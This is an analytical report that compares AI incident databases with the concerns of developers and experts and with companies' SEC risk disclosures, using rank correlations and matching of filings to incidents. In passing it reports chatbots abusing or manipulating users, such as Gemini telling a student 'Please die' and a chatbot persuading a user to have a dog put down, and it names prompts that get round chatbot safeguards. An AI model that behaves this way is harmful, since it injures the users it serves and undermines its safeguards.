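Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor show a sharp rise, which is better evidence of a trend than either would be alone. The AI Incident Database can grow only as fast as its editors work. The monitor changed its method in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older events, so counts from before and after that date may differ partly because of the software. But both depend heavily on the news, so more journalists writing about AI would raise both counts even if AI systems failed no more often.

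### Risk type, intent and stage

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into domains. The largest domain is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. The current edition gives this order without percentages. In an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents and the safety domain for 22%. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents from 2025.

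Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents in that earlier edition, and about 27% of the whole database. In both editions, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake videos, which are convincing fakes of real people.

About half of all incidents were intentional. For a company that wants to check its worries about its own AI systems, the unintentional half is a better comparison, because a stranger's deepfake scam doesn't show whether the company's loan model works. The intentional half is more relevant to a finance department worried about faked calls from the chief executive.

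Only 2% of incidents happened before deployment. This figure is a poor measure of how often developers make mistakes, because a flaw they introduce may harm nobody until people use the system, and editors normally exclude errors that never leave testing.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also estimates how the European Union's AI Act would classify each incident. It puts 5% in the prohibited category and 26% in the high-risk category, compared with 3% and 35% in the earlier edition. New incidents alone could explain the fall in the high-risk share only if the database had added at least 350, none of them high-risk. At least part of the fall more likely comes from a change in how the Initiative's model applies the categories. The Initiative reports that its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

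### Why RiskNet has a different ranking

Zhang and colleagues built RiskNet from 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles. They used keyword filters and a language model to narrow these to about 777,000 reports of AI risk, of which 264,776 described a specific event. Merging reports of the same event left 54,386 incidents. When they classified the incidents with a version of the MIT scheme, unreliable performance was the most common category.

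| Risk type | Share in RiskNet |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.78% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.75% |
| False or misleading information | 11.08% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 9.09% |
| Leaking or inferring private information | 5.92% |

RiskNet's results are closer to the MIT tracker's than they first appear. The tracker's headline ranks broad domains, while this table ranks the narrower risk types within them. Cyberattacks and fraud both belong to the malicious actors domain and together come to 29.9%, well ahead of unreliable performance. An incident can have several labels, so the sum may count some incidents twice, but malicious actors could easily be the largest domain in RiskNet too.

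The mix within that domain does differ between RiskNet and the AI Incident Database. Fraud's share of RiskNet is less than half its share of the AI Incident Database. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18.16% of RiskNet, while all malicious incidents other than fraud made up about 8% of the AI Incident Database in the tracker's earlier edition.

The choice of news sources probably explains much of this. About 67% of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and another 30% come from English-language web news. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supply about 2%. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to overrepresent English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. A collection of negative news is likely to contain more of the routine stories about products that don't work.

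RiskNet also has a lower threshold for harm. An article must have an identifiable actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place, but the harm can be potential. A report that a company's new assistant keeps giving unreliable answers could qualify, while the AI Incident Database's editors would look for someone harmed as a result.

Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model that assigned the risk types, it scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. Its average score across risk types was 0.37, which suggests that it did much worse on the rarer ones. With this many errors, the gap of 1.6 percentage points between first and second place is very weak evidence that the top two risk types are in the right order.

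RiskNet's total is also uncertain. In a test on 351 known incidents, the merging software produced 476 groups because it sometimes split one event into several. If it split events at the same rate throughout the database, the 54,386 incidents would be about 40,000.

### How the harm comes about

Risk types describe what went wrong but often leave out how it happened. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced the events between deployment and harm in more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm.

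| Mechanism | How it leads to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
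| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased output | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge misses or accepts a bad output | Reviewers confirm implausible accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but suits its setting badly | Scheduling software at Starbucks gives staff unpredictable shifts |

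The cheating case shows how overreliance on faulty output can cause serious harm. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take an English test required for UK visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. That rate should have raised doubts about the software, but human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

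Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, allowing several per incident. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. In another 48, the public information didn't show whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. The difference matters to a company that supplies AI models, because it can restrict what its own customers do but can't control software that a criminal develops.

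Hoffmann classed most incidents in the sample as unintentional, whereas the MIT tracker, using the same database, classed about half as intentional. One likely reason is that Hoffmann treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Many incidents involve negligence or recklessness, which don't fit well into either category.

Misuse is more prominent among incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Li and colleagues took 499 such incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 198 of them (40%) involved malicious use. Another 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI-generated work as human, and 86 involved problems with how developers collected or used data.

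Hallucination contributed to 56 of the 499, or 11%. Most false answers never cause the kind of public harm that the databases require, so this share can be low even though executives often name hallucination as a worry and report it as a problem. Hallucination was mainly a problem in text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio and video. In one recurring kind of case, a lawyer submits invented citations to a court. Li and colleagues labelled such cases as both hallucination and improper use, because the system invented the citations and the lawyer failed to check them.

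When an article didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, the researchers coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong, although nobody knew whether it was.

The largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), coded 1,331 incidents that affected people under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, so the findings mostly reflect what the monitor's software selects from the news.

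The most common harms to individual children concerned their dignity and how others portrayed them (475 incidents, 316 of them involving sexualisation), followed by psychological harm (409). In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so safeguards aimed at its users' own wellbeing could not have protected them.

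The researchers gave each incident one primary failure mode:

| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse and abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

Only 47 incidents had hallucination as their primary failure mode. Another 146 were classified as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, such as a companion chatbot that a lonely teenager comes to depend on.

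Assigning only one failure mode to each incident affects these results. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical failure, although they noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Hoffmann's scheme allows several mechanisms per incident, so this one could also have counted as a failure of human oversight.

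The results also depend on how coders separate the failure modes. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, but malicious use is the primary failure mode in only 228 incidents of any kind. At least 219 of the sexual harms therefore have a different primary label, such as a breach of the norms expected around children. The two coders agreed only moderately on failure modes (0.67, where 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions), and the researchers call these findings provisional. The study gives good evidence that deployment and supervision contribute to harm to children, but the exact figure of 59% deserves little weight.

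### Harms that the categories hide

An incident database can contain a kind of harm without giving users a practical way to find it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in the AI Incident Database. On 1 August 2024, the database had 721 incidents and no filter for workers.

Ledford searched the text of the news reports for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace" and found more than 120 incidents. Ledford read them and kept the 57 in which AI had already contributed to harms or risks for people at work. No single search term would have found all 57. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but searching for that word alone would have missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant.

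One of the 57 concerned an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. Under the MIT scheme, this would most naturally count as unfair treatment of a group, which is correct but doesn't show that the harm happened in the job market. A chart of incidents by risk type would scatter cases of automated hiring and firing among discrimination, unreliable performance and other categories, so a manager who worries about such cases could easily conclude that they are rare.

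The OECD monitor had a tag for workers. Ledford found 600 incidents with that tag in the United States alone between January 2023 and August 2024. But the tag covered people whom AI might replace, people who used AI in their jobs and the engineers who built it. The monitor classed 35% of these incidents as future threats, which Ledford had excluded from the 57. Many concerned arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage.

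Neither number is a good estimate of how often AI harms workers. Ledford's 57 incidents were about 8% of the AI Incident Database, while the later study, which used a language model to sort the database, classed 22.7% of entries as workplace incidents. That classification was based on where an incident happened, whereas Ledford looked at whether AI had affected workers' conditions or prospects.

### What a count can support

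One well-documented entry is enough to show that a kind of failure happens, and often how it happens. In the Arkansas case, the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Another agency could use this case to decide what to test, and as a reason to give people a way to appeal, without knowing how common such errors are.

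The database's creators intended this kind of use. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a hypothetical risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation. Searching the database, the officer would find a case in which software translated "good morning" as "attack them" and the police arrested the man who had posted it. The officer could then make sure users knew they were reading a machine translation.

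A count of entries is a much weaker measure of the amount of harm. A single incident number can cover the many people affected by the Arkansas algorithm or one court filing that a lawyer later corrected. Counting the news reports attached to each incident doesn't solve this problem. McGregor treats that count as a sign of public interest, which depends on how sensational an event is as well as how damaging it is.

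An incident count alone also cannot give a failure rate per use. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and not to assume that a sector with no entries has had no incidents.

Aviation, which inspired the AI Incident Database, has records of both accidents and how far passengers fly. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers flew. The database has no equivalent count of the questions chatbots answered or the job applications software screened.

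## Developers' and experts' concerns set beside recorded incidents

Incident counts can't provide a failure rate, but they show which failures are recorded most often. Two research teams have compared these counts with developers' concerns, both using the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. Developers' priorities look almost like the reverse of the record in one comparison but follow it closely in the other. Much of the difference comes from how each team identified developers' concerns and which labels it used.

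### Eight concerns, measured three ways

Gao and colleagues began with interviews of about an hour each. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and 13 of them took part. They recruited five more people from their own network. Two of the 18 gave no useful answers, which left 16.

The interviewers asked about "AI safety" and let the developers decide what it meant. One developer listed stolen data, racist output, hallucination and serious bugs in code copied from a model. When interviewees brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures, so the study can't show how much developers worry about those topics. The researchers grouped the answers into eight concerns.

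The researchers recruited 130 IT workers for the survey through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They removed 27 who lacked relevant experience, 15 whose descriptions of their projects were unconvincing and two who failed attention checks. The remaining 86 rated how important it was to mitigate each concern. Nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

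Two of the researchers then independently labelled all 874 incidents with the same eight concerns, using as many labels per incident as they needed. In trial rounds, their agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The table shows all three sets of results, with ranks in brackets. Tied concerns share the average of their ranks.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey score (out of 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
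|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data for adapting a model (fine-tuning) | 7 (4) | 4.56 (1) | 66, or 7.6% (5) |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 8 (2.5) | 4.55 (2) | 18, or 2.1% (7) |
| Bad data in the model's original training | 5 (6.5) | 4.52 (3) | 4, or 0.5% (8) |
| Unsafe storage and handling of data | 4 (8) | 4.35 (4.5) | 27, or 3.1% (6) |
| Malicious use | 5 (6.5) | 4.35 (4.5) | 242, or 27.7% (4) |
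| Unreliable performance | 8 (2.5) | 4.27 (6) | 440, or 50.3% (1) |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 (1) | 4.24 (7) | 283, or 32.4% (2) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 (5) | 4.21 (8) | 270, or 30.9% (3) |

Interviewees often raised unreliable performance and harmful output, which are also the most common failures in the database. Gao and colleagues conclude that awareness alone doesn't prevent these failures. Irresponsible use is also common in the database but had the lowest survey score, which the researchers interpret as a lack of attention.

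### A negative correlation and a positive one

Gao and colleagues' figures also allow a rank correlation, which they didn't calculate. A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on order. It is +1 if the order is identical, −1 if one list is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The rank correlation is based on the squared difference between each concern's two ranks. Unreliable performance, for example, ranks sixth in the survey and first among incidents, a difference of 5, which gives 25 when squared. The eight squares add up to 143.5. With eight items, the standard formula gives 1 − 6 × 143.5 / (8 × 63), or −0.71, and a small correction for the tie makes it −0.72. For the interviews, the squares add up to 41 and the correlation is +0.51.

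The same study can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether developers' concerns match recorded incidents. In the survey, developers care most about the problems that appear least often in incident records, but in the interviews they mostly talk about problems that do appear there.

Both correlations are uncertain, partly because they are based on only eight concerns. If the two lists were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.72, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in 20, and one at least as strong as +0.51 about one time in five. A single concern can also change the result a lot. Half of the interviewees raised data leaks, which account for only 18 incidents, and leaving out that concern raises the interview correlation from +0.51 to +0.77.

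The survey scores are also close together, ranging from 4.21 to 4.56, and the median answer for six of the eight concerns was the maximum, 5. The top two could swap places if one respondent changed one answer by a point. If answers to each question had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible for scores this high, each average would have a margin of error of about ±0.17, roughly half the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

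The share of respondents who called a concern "very" or "extremely" important is another fair summary of the same answers. By that measure, harmful output ranks last (78%), below irresponsible use (81%), and the correlation with incidents weakens to about −0.49.

The biggest problem is that the database rarely captures faults in data. Suppose a bank adapts a model using past loan decisions that were unfair to women, and the model then turns down women who should have qualified. If a newspaper reports the biased lending but doesn't describe the training data, someone labelling the incident from that report would choose biased output. A developer who rated bad data as the top concern was worried about the same failure at an earlier stage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that data faults are underreported in a database built around what users experience.

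Four of the eight concerns are about data: fine-tuning, original training, storage and leaks. These four have the fewest recorded incidents and, with one tie, the highest survey scores. The correlation between scores and incidents is +0.4 within this group and −0.2 within the other four concerns, but with so few items, neither can reliably be told apart from zero. Nearly all of the −0.72 correlation therefore comes from the difference between data concerns and the rest, and the database is least reliable for that comparison.

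The developers' projects and the incidents in the database differ in computer vision (software that interprets images) as well as in safety-critical systems. Computer vision was involved in 43% of the incidents but only 15% of the projects that survey respondents described.

### What developers write in model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses statements that developers had written in model cards for their own purposes. A model card is a page describing what an AI model does, how its developers trained it and, ideally, what could go wrong with it. The researchers collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024.

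Only 64,116 of the model cards had a section on risks, limitations or similar matters, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 statements of risk. Many of these statements were copies, because developers who adapt a model often keep the original model's card.

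The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract the statements and sort them into the seven MIT domains. Its labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. They sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database the same way. To represent researchers' concerns, they used the 967 risks then in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which come from published frameworks.

Developers wrote mostly about two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their statements and 27% of incidents. AI system safety, failures and limitations made up 37% of statements and 24% of incidents. The other five domains compare as follows:

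| Domain | Developers' statements | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The clearest gap concerns fraud and manipulation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. All malicious use, including fraud, made up only 4% of developers' statements, and some of those statements were too vague to be useful. In the card for one video-generating model, the developers warn that it "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a scam, a political fake or nothing harmful.

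Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers have the same blind spot, but the evidence for this is weaker. Malicious use made up 17% of the risks researchers listed, only five percentage points below its share of incidents. That 17% also includes disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, so the share for fraud alone is probably well below 15%. It would be more accurate to say that researchers underweighted the risk, although "neglected" is a fair description of the developers' cards.

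Malicious use also makes up 4% of the 2,863 risks left after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates, so copying doesn't explain the developers' low figure. The kind of model probably explains some of it. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models, and the developer of a small translation model has no reason to warn about faked videos. Models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images together, account for 14% of the malicious-use risks, a larger share than in other categories. Developers seem to mention misuse more often when their model could easily be misused. Face-swapping apps used by criminals may also have no model cards.

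Developers were also paying more attention to misuse, whose share of the unique risks rose fourfold between the 2022 and 2024 sets of cards, from a very low base. But incidents changed quickly too. Malicious actors were behind 57% of the 2025 incidents in the earlier edition of MIT's tracker, so the gap may well have widened since.

### Matching order, mismatched shares

The seven domains rank in almost the same order by developers' statements as by recorded incidents, with a rank correlation above +0.9. The only clear difference in order is that developers wrote more about misinformation than about malicious use, whereas the database has more incidents of malicious use. Malicious use also made up a much smaller share of developers' statements than of incidents. For the researchers, the rank correlation across the five domains in the table is zero, mainly because they wrote so much about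 socioeconomic harm and so little about misinformation.

Rao and colleagues see the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and seldom makes the news. That is reasonable, but for the same reasons the incident record can't show whether the researchers are right.

A correlation above +0.9 is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' −0.72, because both teams used nearly the same incidents. Part of the difference comes from the labels. The MIT scheme has no domain for bad data, so a model card's warning about biased training data and a biased decision that results from such data both count as discrimination. Gao and colleagues label the two separately, and the first ranked high among developers' concerns while the second ranked high among incidents.

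The type of question probably matters as well. Developers choose what to mention in an interview or a model card, and both kinds of mention correlate positively with incidents. In the survey, they rated a list on which nearly everything seemed very important. A company that wants to know its developers' priorities may learn more by asking what comes to mind first than by asking for scores out of five. This lesson is tentative because it rests on 16 interviews and a great deal of copied text.

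The two teams' findings differ most on overreliance. Gao and colleagues found irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9% of incidents, while Rao and colleagues put only 2% in the human-computer interaction domain, which covers overreliance and loss of human control. If an employer let software dismiss staff without any human check, Gao and colleagues could label the incident as both unreliable performance and irresponsible use. Rao and colleagues' shares add up to 100%, so they would in effect count it once, most likely as a system failure. Gao and colleagues' label is also broader because it includes using software for purposes its developers never intended.

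The claim that developers overlook overreliance depends heavily on which team's labels one accepts. By the first count, developers badly underrate a very common failure, but by the second, they write little about a failure that is also rare in the incident record. The higher figure is more useful to a company deciding where to add human checks because it counts every incident in which use of the system was part of the problem, though it doesn't measure overreliance alone.

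### Experts' severity ratings and incident counts

The expert judgements in Thompson's slides come from a larger study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own answers.

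Few of these experts are practitioners, meaning people who build or run AI at a company. About 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, and about 17% at companies, including 4% at leading AI developers. The panel did include risk and governance staff from financial services and other large companies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

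Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked them how likely each of five levels of harm was to result from a given risk by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. Experts divided 100 points among the levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

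The expected severity of a risk is the average severity level, weighted by the points an expert gives each level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to levels 1 through 5, which gives an expected severity of 2.55.

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity, with their share of incidents in Rao and colleagues' analysis. The shares are upper limits calculated from the totals for each domain.

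| Risk type | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Under 12% |
| Competitive races that lead to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 4% at most |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | About 1% at most |
| Power and benefits concentrated in few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4% at most |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 13% at most |

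The largest difference is for cyberattacks and weapons. They share the highest expected severity, and when all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, they chose this category most often (26.8%). Yet nearly all the malicious incidents Rao and colleagues found were fraud or disinformation, leaving about 1% of the database for cyberattacks and weapons.

This gap also depends on the incident record used. In RiskNet, the collection drawn largely from negative Chinese news, the same risk type made up 18% of incidents and ranked second. The experts' views on cyberattacks therefore agree fairly well with RiskNet but hardly at all with the AI Incident Database.

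The next largest differences are for risks that are common in the incident records but absent from the experts' top five for both severity and concern. The system safety domain accounts for 24% of incidents, most of them involving unreliable performance, and fraud accounts for 15%. False information is the best match, since it ranked fifth for severity and its domain accounts for 13% of incidents. Incident records are a poor test of the experts' judgement on power concentration, competitive races and other slow-moving harms.

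The incident record also can't be used to check whether the experts' probabilities are too high, since most of the period they cover is still to come. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The order of the top five is even less certain than the probabilities, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth.

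Even within one panel, the ranking of overreliance depended heavily on the question. Experts placed it eighth among their top concerns but 20th out of 24 for severity. All of them chose top concerns, but only those with relevant expertise rated severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field. They also suggest that the severity scale misses some of what concerned the experts. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not psychological harm, so a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot would be hard to rate. Overreliance accounts for between 2% and 31% of incidents, depending on the labels used, which is too wide a range to show which ranking is better.

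### Do developers rate only what they can control?

These results may not show that developers are mistaken. Gao and colleagues asked in their survey, for example, how important it was "to mitigate risks of the software being used irresponsibly by end-users". That question is about what to work on, so a developer who knows that irresponsible use is common might still give it a low score because they think preventing it is the customer's job.

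Some of the evidence supports this reply. On a four-point scale of how regularly they carried out each practice, respondents scored 3.22 for testing against bad model behaviour and 2.94 for testing against misuse. Collecting users' feedback about failures scored lowest of all the surveyed practices, at 2.86, which Gao and colleagues attribute partly to developers seeing it as outside their job. The reply is particularly convincing for malicious use, because a team building a customer service chatbot can do nothing about a fraudster who fakes a video with somebody else's software, and such cases make up much of what the database records as misuse.

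However, the survey ranking doesn't closely follow how much control developers have over each risk. These developers build on ready-made models, so they can't change a model's original training data and can at best choose a different model, yet they ranked that data third. They have much more influence over whether their product works reliably, but ranked this only sixth, below malicious use.

The reply is also weaker for irresponsible use, the concern with the lowest score, than for malicious use, because developers can influence how customers use their products, including how much they rely on them. For example, a developer of software that recommends dismissing employees can require a manager to confirm each dismissal, show how uncertain the recommendation is, or log cases in which managers approve everything. Several of Gao and colleagues' interviewees already filtered or monitored their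 models' inputs and outputs. One used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures, which protects the developer more than the user.

Most of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated the developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk, and agreement was particularly strong on malicious use. They rated members of the public who are affected by AI as much less responsible. These results don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' respondents, who adapt other companies' models, but one expert held specialised developers primarily responsible too, because they choose a system's default settings. Another expert, writing about discrimination, disagreed and compared AI developers to knife makers, who would end up making only blunt knives if they were blamed more for stabbings than the attackers were.

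The reply probably explains part of the low score for irresponsible use, and it rules out treating that score as an estimate of how often such use occurs. Gao and colleagues didn't ask developers how common they thought each failure was, or whose job it was to prevent it. Asking both questions would distinguish a developer who underestimates irresponsible use from one who leaves prevention to the customer. The second developer hasn't misjudged how often it happens, but the product is no safer unless the customer has actually taken on that job.

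## Company risk disclosures set beside recorded incidents

The law requires companies that sell shares to the US public to tell investors about their most significant risks in their annual reports. False or incomplete statements can lead to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges, whereas a developer who underrates a risk in a survey faces no penalty. The reports are also public and dated, so researchers can check whether a company had acknowledged a kind of AI failure before one happened.

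### What counts as a material risk

Companies disclose these risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual report, Form 10-K. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires them to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. The text of the rule published by FindLaw also requires the company to explain how each risk affects the company or its securities. The rule can therefore leave out even a very serious harm to people outside the company if it does not affect the company or its securities.

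In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI under Risk Factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may worry about rivals or criminals using AI, and others may have copied a warning that had become standard.

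Many of these warnings describe how a failure would harm the company rather than the failure itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. The National Law Review reports that the most common AI risk among S&P 500 companies is damage to reputation, cited by 38%. A biased hiring tool, a data leak and an abusive chatbot can all damage a reputation, so readers can't tell from a warning about reputation alone which failure the company has in mind.

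Lawyers help draft risk factors, and companies have a reason to list many of them, because a company that has warned of a risk is harder to accuse of hiding it. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins considers risk factors excessively long and defensive. A risk factor is therefore good evidence that a company recognised a risk by a certain date, but poor evidence of how much anyone there worried about it.

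### Matching 1,901 incidents with filings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had disclosed the kinds of AI harm in which they were later involved. They combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, then removed duplicates and events without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. The filings included annual and quarterly reports, as well as the "current" reports that companies file in between to announce particular events.

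A language model labelled each incident with one of the 24 MIT risk types. It then searched 7,495 risk-factor passages that mentioned AI for the same types and identified a type in 2,367 of them. Its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 out of 1 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages.

The next step excluded most incidents, because 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. The excluded companies include OpenAI, which is private but has more linked incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Another 329 incidents lacked a suitable filing either before or after the event, leaving 1,901.

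For each of these, the researchers asked two questions. Had the company already disclosed the incident's risk type, in its latest annual report or a quarterly report since then? And did it disclose that type in its next annual or quarterly report, or report the incident itself? The answers give four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Disclosed before | Disclosed after | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
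| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's chatbot threatens a student |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posts an unintelligible image by itself |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems keep collecting data on minors |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | Google's search changes cut traffic to Turkish news sites |

Both Google incidents date from November 2024. In one, a student asked the Gemini chatbot for help with homework about ageing, and it replied with abuse that ended in "Please die". Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in January 2024 that its AI work might lead to "harmful content" and repeated the warning in its next annual report, so its disclosures covered this incident. In the other, Google changed its search algorithms and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic, which threatened their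 income and press freedom. Alphabet named no matching type of risk in either report, so its disclosures did not cover this incident.

A company can leave an incident out of its risk disclosures without breaking the law. Alphabet may have judged, perhaps correctly, that lost traffic at some Turkish news sites did not matter to its investors.

### The harms that companies left out

Half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. This share varied greatly by kind of harm.

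Companies disclosed the matching type of risk for 67% of system failures (security weaknesses, false or misleading information, and unreliable performance). They did so for only 4 of the 169 incidents (2%) involving what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms (damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power). The rate was 36–45% for incidents involving discrimination, privacy, toxic content, working conditions and unsafe use.

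The same pattern appears when the incidents are grouped by victim. Companies missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

Fraud, scams and manipulation are a partial exception among the types that companies disclose fairly often, since 42% of these incidents were missed. In most of them, an outsider misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam ads on Facebook. The victims lose the money, while US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

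The fraud figure comes from a small and unusual sample of fewer than 100 incidents. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, mainly because the records often name no company that provided or deployed the system. The typical deepfake scam is made by an unknown criminal with unknown software, so there is no company whose filings could be checked.

### Could chance explain the pattern?

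If a company lists many AI risks, its list will match many of its incidents by chance. If companies with long lists had mostly system failures, system failures would look well disclosed even if the companies had no insight into their own risks.

To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Suppose a company has warned of unreliable performance but not of disinformation, and in one year it has six incidents of unreliable performance and four of disinformation. Before shuffling, all six of the first group count as disclosed and none of the four in the second do. Shuffling reassigns the ten labels at random, so on average 60% of each group would count as disclosed. The company's overall rate stays at 60%, but any link between the kind of harm and disclosure disappears.

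| Type disclosed before the incident | Expected after shuffling | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 54% | 62% |
| Social system harms | 29% | 1% |

The two expected shares differ because system failures occurred more often at companies with broad disclosures and in years when disclosures were broad. That alone would produce a gap of 25 percentage points, but the actual gap is 61 points.

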